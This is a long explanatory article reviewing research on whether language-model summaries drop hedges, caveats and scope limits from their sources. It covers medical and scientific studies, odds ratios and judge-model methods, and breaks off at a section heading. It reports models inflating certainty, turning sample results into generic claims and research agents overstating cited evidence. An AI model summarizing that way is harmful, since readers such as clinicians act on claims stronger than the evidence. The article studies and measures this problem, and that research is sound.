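# Do language-model summaries drop hedges and caveats as human intermediaries do?

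## What hedges, caveats and scope limits are, and how a summary loses them

Large language models are programs that learn to write by training on huge amounts of text. People increasingly use them to summarize scientific papers, medical records, news and meeting minutes, and those who read the summary often never open the original. Press officers, journalists, assistants and intelligence analysts did this work long before language models existed, and still do. Here, an intermediary is a person or model that reads a report and passes on a version of it to someone who does not read the original.

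A qualifier is wording that limits a claim, such as "may", "in this sample" or "not yet verified". When an intermediary repeats a claim without its qualifier, the reader receives a stronger claim than the writer made. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) cites several studies in which scientists and science reporters often exaggerated or overgeneralized findings. Whether language models do the same, and whether they do it more or less than people, is a newer question. To measure this, researchers must first define what counts as losing a qualifier.

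### Four kinds of qualifier

A hedge is a word or phrase that marks a claim as less than certain, as "may" does in "the drug may cause drowsiness". *Annotating Scientific Uncertainty* (2025) gathers lists of hedges from earlier studies, including "could", "might", "suggest", "seem" and "to our knowledge". These words have imprecise meanings. The linguist George Lakoff argued in 1973 that natural concepts have vague edges and that hedges make a statement fuzzier or less fuzzy. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) build on that idea by treating each hedge as a range of probabilities. They showed native speakers of seven languages a model's answers, worded with varying confidence, and asked for the lowest and highest probability the model seemed to give each answer. The English speakers' ranges averaged about 23 percentage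 points wide. Italian and Hindi speakers read the weakest expressions as more confident than the other groups did.

To deal with this vagueness, US intelligence agencies require analysts to use fixed terms for probability. Under *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, "likely" means 55–80% and "unlikely" means 20–45%.

A scope limit ties a result to the people, place, time or quantity studied, as in "among 60 nurses at one hospital". Verb tense alone can set one. Peters and Chin-Yee count "was" as narrower than "is", because a result in the past tense refers to a particular sample. They also look for generics, which are unquantified statements about a whole category. Their example is "parental warmth is protective", which could mean some parents, most or all. A summary overgeneralizes when its conclusion is broader than the one in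 its source.

A caveat is a separate statement of a limitation, risk, exception or dissent, such as "Two patients fainted." It usually has its own sentence, so an intermediary can drop it without changing the main claim. According to a research brief from the National Intelligence University, the September 11 attacks and the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs led the US Congress in 2004 to require evaluations of whether intelligence products "properly caveat and express uncertainties".

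A status note, such as "according to the supplier; not yet verified", records where a claim came from and whether anyone has checked it. It differs from a hedge, since a writer can state an unchecked claim without "may" or hedge a claim that ten people have checked. The intelligence directive covers the two separately. It calls for analysts to describe a source's access, validation, motivation and possible bias. It also forbids them to put a confidence level ("high confidence") and a degree of likelihood ("likely") in the same sentence, because the first is about the basis for a judgment and the second is about an event.

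### One report and several bad summaries

This invented report contains all four:

> The new seal may reduce leaks in cooling pumps. In 12 pumps at the Harwick plant, leaks fell by a third over one winter. The seal failed in the only pump that ran above 80 °C. These figures come from the manufacturer, and the plant's engineers have not yet checked them.

The hedge is "may". The scope limits are 12 pumps, one plant and one winter. The third sentence is a caveat and the fourth is a status note. A summary can lose them in several ways.

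| Form of loss | A summary with that loss |
| --- | --- |
| Deleted hedge | The new seal reduces leaks in cooling pumps. |
| Deleted scope limits | The new seal may reduce leaks in cooling pumps by a third. |
| Weakened qualifiers | The new seal will probably reduce leaks, though it is less suited to high temperatures. |
| Qualifier separated from its claim | The new seal reduced leaks by a third. (Two pages later: "Some figures in this digest are preliminary.") |
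| Whole claim left out | At Harwick, leaks fell by a third in 12 pumps over one winter, by the manufacturer's unchecked figures. |

The loss of a hedge is easiest to recognize when the hedge is deleted. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, give a real example in which a radiology report described extra empty space behind a patient's breastbone and offered chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one possible explanation among others. Qwen3 (8B), a small open model, paraphrased the sentence to say that the disease was the explanation. A clinician who relied on the paraphrase might start treating a disease that the radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, similarly note that "possible pneumonia" may call for another scan, while a definite diagnosis may lead straight to treatment.

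Weakening is subtler, since some qualifier survives. Du and colleagues sort clinical wording into levels, and "likely" and "possible" fall on different ones. There is also a level for conditions that the writer neither asserts nor denies, as in "rule out pneumonia", which is an instruction to test for it. Moving a phrase from one level to the next changes the meaning even though the result still sounds cautious. Belem and colleagues write the change as a difference,

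δ = c(output) − c(source),

where c is the certainty that a text expresses, from 0 to 1. A positive δ is certainty inflation and a negative δ is certainty deflation. Deflation does happen. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating large language models on medical evidence summarization*, found a summary that conveyed low confidence in a stroke risk for which the source claimed moderate-certainty evidence. Their models were GPT-3.5 and the ChatGPT of that year.

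Counting hedges can miss changes in what they qualify, because a summary can contain as many hedges as its source but attach them to the wrong claims or collect them in a general disclaimer at the end. Du and colleagues therefore record each hedge together with what it modifies, for instance "cannot be excluded" with "pulmonary embolism". Their benchmark has 9,184 such pairs from 1,200 clinical documents.

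When a summary drops a whole claim, it drops the claim's qualifier too, which can be harmless or serious. The last summary in the table no longer predicts anything about other pumps, so it doesn't need the "may". But it also omits the failure above 80 °C, so a plant with hot pumps could buy the wrong seal after reading it, even though every sentence in it is accurate.

Omissions of this kind are hard to catch because they leave nothing in the summary to inspect, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) observe in *COVERAGE-TRACE*. They built 80 pairs of summaries in which one of each pair lacked a particular fact; 24 of those facts were qualifications. They then tested whether detectors could identify the summaries that omitted the fact when given the fact itself, which a reader of the summary would not have. The best conventional detector scored 0.640, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is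 perfect. Their own method changes the fact in the source and measures how much less probable a language model then rates the summary. It scored 0.764 to 0.825 with four open models, but much of that advantage disappeared once they allowed for the effect of rewording alone.

### Invented facts and a model's own confidence

Tang and colleagues distinguish the loss of qualifiers from the best-known fault of language models, making things up. They call a statement a fabricated error when nothing in the source supports or refutes it, such as a summary's claim that exercise improves satisfaction in patients with neck pain, an outcome the review never mentions. When a summary has the wrong degree of certainty, they call it a "certainty illusion". When it omits a detail such as the subtype of dementia, making the conclusion too broad, they call it an omitted attribute. In 2023, their reviewers found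 no fabricated errors in ChatGPT's summaries, but errors of certainty and detail were noticeable across the systems they tested.

Some lost hedges also count as hallucinations. *HALoGEN* (2025), a benchmark for invented content, counts any statement in a summary that is unfaithful to the source as a hallucination, even if it happens to be true. By that rule, "The new seal reduces leaks" is a hallucination if the source said only that the seal "may" reduce leaks, even if the seal later proves excellent. The rule applies only to statements in the summary, so it can catch a deleted hedge, at least if the checker is strict about "may", but it cannot catch a missing caveat when everything that remains is faithful. Such a summary can still misstate how sure the source was.

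Calibration is also different from preserving somebody else's uncertainty. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are right. On multiple-choice questions, Terranova and colleagues found that the probabilities inside a model were better calibrated than the confidence it expressed in words, and that the percentages it stated were the worst calibrated. But the Harwick report has "may" in it because its writer was unsure about the seal, and a summarizing model could keep or delete that word whether its own calibration is good or bad. For this reason, Du and colleagues and Belem and colleagues both set the model's internal confidence aside and compare only the wording of two texts.

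### When leaving a qualifier out is legitimate

Every summary omits something, and some qualifiers can be dropped without losing meaning. For example, "may possibly suggest" can become "may suggest". Readers may also want the practical upshot more than the details of the sample. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that broad statements are an essential part of science when the evidence warrants them, that members of the public reasonably ask what a result means for them now, and that generics can make difficult material accessible. Their experiment still used the source text as the standard. They argue that if a user asks only for a summary, any departure from the scope of the original is a problem.

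That rule is sensible for research because researchers do not have to judge whether each broader claim is justified, but it is stricter than most readers need. A manager who asks whether the seal is worth a trial does not need to know that the plant was Harwick or the season was winter.

A more useful test is whether the omission changes what a reader would believe or do. European consumer law has a similar test in Article 7 of a 2005 directive, in the chapter *Unfair Commercial Practices*. An omission is misleading if the average consumer needs the missing information to make an informed decision, and its absence causes, or is likely to cause, a decision the consumer would not otherwise have made. Hiding the information or giving it unclearly or too late also counts, which would cover a disclaimer two pages after the claim. The article also considers limits of space and time, and whether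 the trader made the information available by other means. The law applies to sellers, but the test works well enough for summaries.

How much an omission matters depends on the reader. If a summary leaves out the failure at 80 °C, someone whose pumps run at 50 °C loses little, but someone whose pumps run at 90 °C loses the most important sentence in the report. An intermediary that does not know the reader has to guess what matters, and experts may disagree with the guess. *OmitEHR* (2026), a system that looks for omissions in summaries of hospital stays, learns what matters from summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were in wide use. Two clinicians reviewed its results for 25 admissions, and at least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 among those that a language-model pipeline had flagged. These counts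 include omissions of every kind, not only of qualifiers. The gap suggests that the number of important omissions found depends a good deal on the search method.

A short summary can often include both the main message and the uncertainty, so brevity often isn't a good reason to drop hedges. The US intelligence directive calls for both a clear main message up front and an explanation of the uncertainty. "The new seal may reduce leaks, but it failed in the one pump above 80 °C, and the plant has not checked the maker's figures" is about half the length of the Harwick report. It leaves out the scope limits, which is fine for a manager considering a trial but less so for one about to order five thousand seals.

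### Models as intermediaries, and readers of many digests

Which of these versions a language model writes depends partly on how people built it and how they prompt it. The prompt is the text the model receives, normally an instruction together with the source. Temperature is a setting that controls how random the output is, with 0 being the most predictable. Developers also train most chatbots on human preferences, by having people compare answers and adjusting the model toward the kind they prefer. An agent is a model that works toward a goal over many steps, using tools such as web search and sometimes passing tasks to other agents. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) notes that when agents report to one another, a result can show what an agent decided but "not how fragile that decision was".

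Suppose a director receives digests of fifty reports a week and has time to open only three of the reports, chosen from the digests alone. If a digest has lost the words "not yet checked", the director is misinformed about that claim and has also lost the best reason to open that report. Comparing the digests with one another doesn't help much either, because a result from 12 pumps looks the same as a result from 12,000 when the sample sizes are left out. Most of the models that Belem and colleagues tested strengthened claims more often than they weakened them, so the errors add up over fifty digests, whereas some might cancel out if both kinds were about equally common.

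## Results about a sample rewritten as results about everyone

Much of the evidence on lost scope limits comes from one experiment by Peters and Chin-Yee. They had ten language models write 4,300 summaries of the abstracts of 200 scientific papers. Half the abstracts came from four medical journals, including *The Lancet* and *JAMA*, and half from journals that cover many fields, such as *Nature* and *Science*. They worked backward from December 2023 until they had 25 research papers from each journal. The models date from 2023 to early 2025 and have since been replaced by newer ones, so their scores are out of date. The coding scheme and the objections to it are still useful.

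### Three ways to widen a claim

Peters and Chin-Yee called a text "generalized" if any of its conclusions had at least one of three features, and "restricted" if none did. They then looked for summaries that had a feature their abstracts lacked.

The first feature is the generic claim. In one abstract, researchers reported that patients who took aspirin after a hip or knee replacement for osteoarthritis had more symptomatic blood clots within 90 days than those who took enoxaparin, another anti-clotting drug. LLaMA 3.3, an open model from Meta, turned this into the statement that enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" at preventing such clots after these operations. The summary omits the 90 days and the osteoarthritis, and presents a result about certain patients as a property of the drug. Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as a shift from a quantified claim to a generic one. A claim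 counts as quantified if it is about a specific set of people or things, even if it contains no number.

The second is the present tense. In one abstract, drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats than avoiding caffeine. In ChatGPT-3.5's summary, coffee "does not significantly increase" them.

The third is a recommendation. According to one abstract, the findings had "immediate implications for government communicators". Anthropic's Claude 2 wrote that government communicators "should consider" more formal designs, advice that the abstract's conclusion did not give.

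Two people coded every text. A third, who did not know where each text came from, coded 100 of them as a check. Their agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so other people can apply the scheme and get similar answers.

Some of the three shifts were much more common than others. Given a plain request for a summary, GPT-4 Turbo introduced a generic in 51 of 200 summaries and changed past tense to present in 41, but it added a recommendation in only 5 and removed one in 7. The other three older models also removed recommendations more often than they added them. At least with that prompt, these models broadened claims about the world without making recommendations more common.

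### What "39 times" means

The table gives the plain-prompt results for the 100 medical abstracts that all ten models summarized. API access means the researchers used the model through a programming interface instead of a chat website. The odds ratios come from the published regression, which also includes data from other prompts and, for the older models, from the other 100 abstracts.

| Text | Access | Generalized, out of 100 | Odds ratio |
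| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original abstracts | | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | API | 34 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | API | 50 | 2.6 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | API | 51 | 2.6 |
| Claude 2 | API | 19 | 0.9 |
| ChatGPT-4o | website | 65 | 9.0 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | website | 41 | 2.4 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | API | 89 | 39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | website | 31 | 1.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | website | 40 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek | website | 46 | 3.2 |

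Peters and Chin-Yee write that LLaMA 3.3's summaries were 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain a generalized conclusion. Taken literally, that is impossible, since 39 times 20% is 780%. The figure is a ratio of odds, and odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

Results were generalized in 20% of the abstracts (p₀) and 89% of the LLaMA 3.3 summaries (p₁). This is a large increase, to about four and a half times the share in the abstracts. The odds rose from 0.25 to about 8.1, so the raw odds ratio is about 32. The regression gives 39 because it matches each summary with its own abstract and adjusts for other conditions.

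The same goes for the overall result that model summaries were "twice as likely" to contain a generalized conclusion, which means that the odds doubled. The share among all 200 abstracts was 54%, and doubling the odds from there gives about 70%.

The paper's other well-known figure, 26–73%, is a difference between two counts. ChatGPT-4o produced 65 generalized summaries from 100 abstracts, 20 of which were already generalized, a difference of 45. Peters and Chin-Yee call this the overall count. It is a net figure, because a summary that narrows its abstract cancels one that widens it. Their specific count includes only summaries that had a generalized conclusion when their abstract had none. ChatGPT-4o had 48 of these and 3 summaries that dropped their abstract's generalized conclusion, which gives the net 45.

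Both counts are out of all 100 abstracts, though only 80 could be widened in this sense. Of those 80, ChatGPT-4o widened 60%, LLaMA 3.3 widened 89%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet widened about 18% (14 abstracts).

The range of 26–73% comes from three of the ten models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3, across three prompts. The 73% figure is for LLaMA 3.3 with a prompt that asked for accuracy. Utrecht University's own announcement, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, says the models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73 per cent of cases, but does not mention that this figure comes from one model and one prompt. "Inaccurate" is also stronger than the study supports, because the coders never judged whether the broader claims were true.

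Peters and Chin-Yee report that summaries from six of the ten models were significantly broader than the abstracts and that those from the Claude models were not. One of the six, ChatGPT-4.5, had a p-value of 0.047, which misses the threshold of 0.025 that they set for that regression to allow for running more than one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a p-value of 0.064. The raw counts for these two models were 41 and 40, both about double the abstracts' 20, so it makes little sense to classify them differently. Claude 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did stay close to their sources, but the evidence for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is best read as inconclusive.

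When Peters and Chin-Yee gave several models the same texts again, they found no significant difference between rounds. The models' behavior was fairly stable, whether or not one accepts the study's scoring method.

### How much depends on tense

The three features overlap more than the scheme suggests. Generics are in the present tense by definition, and recommendations normally are too, so a text with either feature will almost always have the present-tense feature as well. The published counts fit this. For all four older models, under every prompt with a breakdown, the number of specific overgeneralizations equals the number of summaries that moved from past to present tense. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 Turbo has 41 of each and LLaMA 2 has 43 of each. The counts of summaries that narrowed their abstracts match in the same way.

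Peters and Chin-Yee don't discuss the match, and they give no breakdown by type for the newer models. If the pattern holds for those models too, the headline score measures whether a summary put a conclusion in the present tense when its abstract had no present-tense conclusion. Many of those summaries will also have introduced a generic, but the tables don't show how many changed only the tense.

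The researchers think that changing the past tense to the present widens a claim by itself. Utrecht University illustrates their view with an example in which "The treatment was effective in this study" becomes "The treatment is effective". The rewrite clearly overgeneralizes, but it also drops "in this study", which limits the claim more than the past tense does.

In one of the paper's own examples, only the tense changed. Researchers had written that, among adults with obesity, bariatric surgery "was associated" with fewer obesity-related cancers and fewer cancer deaths than no surgery. DeepSeek kept the population, the comparison with no surgery and the attribution ("The study concluded that"), but changed "was associated" to "is associated". The coders classed this as a generic and counted it as an overgeneralization, though a doctor would probably make the same decisions after reading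 either version.

ChatGPT-4o summarized a study of women who had had diabetes in pregnancy. In the abstract, each additional healthy factor "was associated with an incrementally lower risk" of type 2 diabetes, but in the summary, every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk". This changes a correlation into a cause, and a patient could well act on it. The scheme has no category for that change, so the example is counted as a change of tense and given the same weight as DeepSeek's.

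Evidence on whether readers notice tense is mixed. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people and two chatbots to rate how widely 18 research conclusions applied, on a five-point scale. Past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than generics on average, and the drop was larger among psychologists than among laypeople. An earlier study of laypeople by Clelland and Haigh had found no difference. Peters and colleagues suggest that the experts in their sample may explain the disagreement. If so, the past tense leads specialists to read a conclusion as applying less widely, but it may not have that effect on other readers.

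LLaMA 3.3's claim about enoxaparin is still a serious change, because it alters much more than grammar. But a score of 45 or 69 combines serious changes with trivial ones, and nobody has published the proportions.

### Whether newer models were worse

Peters and Chin-Yee also conclude that newer models tended to overgeneralize more than older ones. One difficulty is that the older models summarized all 200 abstracts and the newer ones only the 100 medical abstracts. Of the 100 abstracts from multidisciplinary journals, 88 already contained a generalized conclusion, compared with 20 of the medical ones, and a summary of an already generalized abstract could hardly count as broader. GPT-4 Turbo's surplus over the full set was 33, of which 30 came from the medical half.

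Comparing GPT-4 Turbo's 16.5% on the full set with ChatGPT-4o's 45% therefore overstates the rise. On the same medical abstracts, the figures are 30% and 45%. The regression corrects for some of this by matching summaries with their abstracts, but the percentages are not adjusted.

The older and newer models are also hard to compare because the researchers did not access them all in the same way. They used the API for LLaMA 2 and Claude 2, and both the API and the website for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In March 2025 they tested five of the six newer models through websites only. As Peters and colleagues explain in their later paper, chatbots add their own instructions and safety layers to the underlying model. Chatbots may also run at a temperature that the company does not disclose, and temperature mattered in this experiment. A difference between Claude 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could therefore come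 from the models or from how they were accessed.

Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant difference between website summaries and API summaries at a temperature of 0.7 (odds ratio 0.77, p = 0.42). This is some reassurance about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which they tested both ways. It can't establish how the newer models would have behaved through an API, because most of them have no API results to compare.

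The comparison between LLaMA 2 70B and LLaMA 3.3 70B avoids both problems. The models come from the same developer, and the researchers tested both through the API at the same temperature, with the same prompt and the same medical abstracts. The count rose from 51 to 89. This is the study's best evidence that a newer model can be much worse, and differences in access don't explain it, but it covers only one model family. Among OpenAI's models, ChatGPT-4o scored higher than GPT-4 Turbo on the medical abstracts and ChatGPT-4.5 scored lower. Claude's counts rose from 19 to 31 to 40, but the researchers switched from the API to the website between the first two. DeepSeek had no predecessor in the test. "Newer models tend to be worse" reasonably describes these ten models, but it is a poor basis for predicting how later ones will perform.

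### What a summary is for

Grawitch makes a more basic objection in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, accepting that the models drifted from the wording of the abstracts but doubting that this makes the summaries wrong. Abstracts in leading medical journals are about as cautious as scientific writing gets. Scientists routinely interpret and extend their findings in the discussion sections of the same papers, often further than any of the summaries did, and readers expect a summary to include some interpretation of this kind. On this view, the study measures how closely summaries follow a text but does not show which departures are exaggerations and which are ordinary inferences.

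He is right about what the study measures. The researchers answer with their rule that a summary should not widen a claim when the prompt asks only for a summary. In an email quoted in Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, Peters adds that a generalization can look harmless or even helpful until one notices that the meaning has changed.

The appeal to discussion sections has a weakness in this experiment. A scientist who generalizes in a discussion has seen the data and the earlier literature, and a reader can check the reasoning on the page, whereas the models had only an abstract. When LLaMA 3.3 summarized a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide in young people, it called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option". The abstract's conclusion was that two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks,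 with no effect on body mass index. It did not call the drug safe. A reader who wanted the practical upshot would be worse off with this summary than with a short faithful one, so the summary's purpose does not excuse the change, though it does excuse DeepSeek's "is associated" and probably the sentence about coffee.

The standard can mislead in the other direction as well. Peters, Sherling and Chin-Yee (2024), in *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research*, found that 52.5% of the medical articles they reviewed extended results beyond the national population that the researchers had sampled. A summary that repeats such a claim gets a perfect score, and one that sensibly narrows it counts as an undergeneralization. Comparing a summary with the abstract therefore shows how the model changed the scope, but it is a much weaker guide to what the scope should have been.

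Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, propose testing instead whether the reader can still recover the context that a summary removed. They want AI tools for scientific literature to report how much context they left out and how recoverable it is. A broad sentence would do better on this test if it gave readers a clear way to find the trial's population and duration, but this wouldn't help readers who never look them up.

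### Tests on later models

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have applied the three-part coding scheme to models released in 2026. Grawitch tried the original prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using the researchers' own article as the text, and found that the same kinds of generalization "did not reliably appear". He rightly calls the test anecdotal, since it used only one article.

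Peters and colleagues asked people and chatbots which wording would best report a statistically significant finding of medium size. Of the people, 6% chose the bare generic ("XYZ is an effective treatment") and 64% chose "This study suggests". ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic 52% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3.1 mostly preferred "This study suggests", as the people did. Preferring a wording is different from using it in a summary, but if ChatGPT-5's preference carried over to its summaries, it would produce overgeneralizations.

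Models can also err toward caution, depending on the task. In *CalBrief*, Fu, Kang and Zhao (2026) gave models small collections of related papers and 96 conclusions drawn from them, and asked whether the support for each conclusion was moderate or weak. Kimi-K2.6 matched the human labels on 69%, GLM-5.1 on 65% and Qwen3-32B on 64%. Answering "moderate" every time would have scored 64%. When Fu and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash and added the options "uncertain" and "insufficient evidence", all three became more conservative than the human labels. Both tests measured how models judge evidence, and a model that does this well might still make overly broad claims when it writes a summary.

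*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) is the closest test of recent systems. It covers seven systems that search for sources and write long reports with citations. For each main conclusion in a report, one model collected supporting evidence from the cited documents and another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A third then scored the conclusion from 1, for a fair statement of the evidence, to 5. The researchers treat 3 or more as materially misleading. They describe a recurring fault called "scope expansion", in which a result from a particular setup is stated without its limits. For example, one report said that a class of image-recognition models needed substantially fewer parameters than the alternatives, when the cited work showed savings in training cost for some of them in particular comparisons.

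On a set of 65 research questions, the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more was 27% for GPT Sol 5.6, 29% for GPT Luna 5.6, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The exact shares are uncertain, because a human annotator who checked a sample agreed with only 62% of the scores of 3 or more. The scores also combine scope with certainty and the handling of conflicting sources, so the difference between these shares and the 2025 figures can't be read as a trend. Still, both Claude models did worse here than both GPT models, which is a reason not to rely on Peters and Chin-Yee's 2025 advice to choose Claude for summarizing science.

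Part of the overstatement arose because the systems opened few of the pages they cited (19% for Luna and 2% for Sonnet 5), so many qualifiers may never have reached the models. To test how much this mattered, Singha Roy and colleagues turned off web search and gave both models the full text of the documents they had cited, which is closer to ordinary summarizing. Most of the overstatement remained. On the questions they reran, the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more fell from 29% to 23% for Luna and from 61% to 51% for Sonnet 5.

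## Uncertain statements made definite or left out

Singha Roy and colleagues scored scope and certainty together, so their figures don't show how often a model turns a tentative sentence into a definite one. Two other studies from 2026 measured this directly. Belem and colleagues gave models one sentence at a time and compared each sentence's certainty with that of the model's version. Du and colleagues labeled thousands of statements in clinical notes by certainty, then checked which ones remained after a model condensed or rewrote the notes. Both report results for a single pass of summarizing or rewriting.

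### Which of two sentences is more certain

Belem and colleagues start from δ, the certainty of the output minus the certainty of the source. Their distortion rate is the share of pairs in which the two differ:

distortion rate = (pairs with δ > 0 + pairs with δ < 0) ÷ all pairs

If a model rewrites 100 sentences, strengthening 30 and weakening 15, its distortion rate is 45% and its ratio of inflation to deflation is 2. A slight change counts as much as a large one in both measures.

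Estimating δ is the hard part. The researchers first tried existing classifiers that score each text separately, but these gave nearly the same high score to most of the confident sentences. One classifier gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" that the liver plays a part in a disease, and 0.999 to the same sentence with "strongly support" instead.

They therefore showed both texts to a judge model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, without identifying the source, and asked which one communicated its main finding more confidently. The judge answered on a five-point scale from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". Because the order of the texts can affect a model's answer, the researchers asked twice, swapping the texts the second time. If both answers favored the same text, they kept the milder answer. If the answers contradicted each other, which happened with 7–13% of paraphrased findings and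 10–18% of findings rewritten as news, they recorded no change.

To check the judge, Belem and colleagues had 129 people answer the same question about 20 pairs each, from a pool of 240. The people agreed with each other only weakly (an alpha of about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the judge had no clear right answer to match. The researchers compared each person's answers with the average of everyone else's, and did the same for the judge. The judge's correlation with the average was 0.47, while the typical person's was 0.34. This is a decent reason to trust the judge's totals over hundreds of pairs, but not its answer on any one pair. The people saw only scientific findings, so nobody has checked the judge's radiology results this way.

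A pilot test gives some idea of the noise in the judge's ratings. The researchers had models edit sentences to raise their certainty, lower it or keep it the same. The judge correctly identified 91 of 100 strengthened sentences and 99 of 100 weakened ones, but it reported a change in 13 of the 100 pairs meant to be equal, calling 9 stronger and 4 weaker. The pilot used a simpler question with three possible answers, so these figures don't apply exactly to the main results. But part of any distortion rate is probably noise, and that noise may be skewed toward inflation.

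### How often certainty changed, and by how much

Belem and colleagues used 397 findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of which contained wording such as "suggests" or "could represent". The table gives the distortion rate for each task, in percent.

| Model | Paraphrase a finding | Rewrite it as news | Paraphrase an X-ray sentence | Simplify it for a patient |
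| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

The highest rates come from the news task, whose prompt had the model imagine being a *New York Times* journalist and included no instruction to keep the meaning. These rates were well above the 23.9% that the same judge found in news sentences written by people. In one example, researchers wrote that their studies "provide evidence" that growth factors can make an amputation wound regenerate. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed this to "Scientists have discovered", while GPT-5.4 nano kept "provide evidence".

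Paraphrasing is a fairer test of whether models preserve certainty, because a paraphrase should keep the original meaning. Here too, the judge found changes in certainty in 37.5–64% of the scientific findings. For example, one paper said that people's happiness at having a child "may be" strongest when they first experience it, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote that it "is" strongest then.

But most of the changes were slight. When Belem and colleagues counted only pairs that the judge rated "clearly" different, the rates for news rewriting fell from 44–75% to 4.3–15.6%. In one of their examples of inflation, "We show" became "Our findings demonstrate", a change few readers would notice. The lower range is probably closer to how often a rewrite would change what a reader believes, though a slight change could still matter in a diagnosis.

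According to the paper's summary, most models were 1.5–2 times as likely to strengthen a claim as to weaken it. On the scientific sentences, this was true of Claude Haiku 4.5 (a ratio of 1.5), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (1.7) and Qwen3 (2.0), while GPT-5.4 nano (0.9) and Llama 3.3 (1.0) were about even. On the X-ray sentences, GPT-5.4 nano had the highest ratio (3.0), and Llama 3.3 was the only model that weakened claims more often than it strengthened them (0.6).

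The Llama result may be due to the judge. Belem and colleagues repeated their analysis with one of the older classifiers, which detected fewer changes overall, in 25–36% of paraphrased findings and 6–13% of paraphrased X-ray sentences. According to that classifier, Llama 3.3 strengthened 11.8% of the X-ray sentences it paraphrased and weakened only 1.2%.

The mix of sentences can also produce a lopsided ratio, because tentative sentences have more room to become stronger and definite ones have more room to become weaker. Belem and colleagues therefore ranked the sources by certainty and compared the bottom and top quarters. On the scientific sentences, every model except GPT-5.4 nano strengthened 50–75% of the least certain sources and weakened 20–50% of the most certain ones. Some confident sentences also became stronger. In one study, three in four participants "perceived" that certain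 alcohol advertisements broke the advertising code. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that the participants "identified" the advertisements as violations, which implies that they were right.

Shortening explains only part of the added certainty. Shorter rewrites did tend to be more certain, as expected if hedges are among the first words cut. But among news rewrites within one word of the source's length, several models still made roughly half more certain than the source. Random word choice doesn't explain this, since setting the temperature to 0 increased distortion in all five models.

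### Larger models

The five models above are fairly small or, in Llama's case, old. Belem and colleagues tested larger models on two of the tasks in spring 2026. "Changed" is the distortion rate, and "stronger" is the share of all rewrites that were more certain than their source, both in percent.

| Model | News: changed | X-ray paraphrase: changed | News: stronger | X-ray paraphrase: stronger |
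| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 44.3 | 25.8 | 23.2 | 20.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39.5 | 11.1 | 15.1 | 9.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1 | 19.0 | 15.1 | 16.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 49.6 | 19.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.8 | 27.0 | 40.1 | 11.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7 | 27.4 | 31.7 | 17.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3 | 24.3 | 48.6 | 14.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5 | 18.6 | 49.9 | 15.5 |

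The larger Claude models changed fewer news sentences than Haiku but did hardly any better on X-ray sentences. Gemini 3.5 Flash changed slightly fewer news sentences than the smaller Gemini model but strengthened slightly more. The Claude and Gemini models differ in version as well as size, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of size.

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini both weakened more news sentences than they strengthened, a result the paper does not discuss. GPT-5.4 changed 46.1% of the sentences and strengthened 15.1%, which leaves 31% weakened, about twice as many. GPT-5.4 mini was also the judge, but the older classifier found the same pattern in its news sentences (16.4% weaker and 10.8% stronger), which makes it less likely that the judge was simply favoring its own family. On X-ray sentences, the same two models mostly strengthened claims, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 weakened more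 than it strengthened. Inflation is therefore common but not universal, and whether a model tends to strengthen or weaken claims can depend on the task.

### Whole abstracts and reports

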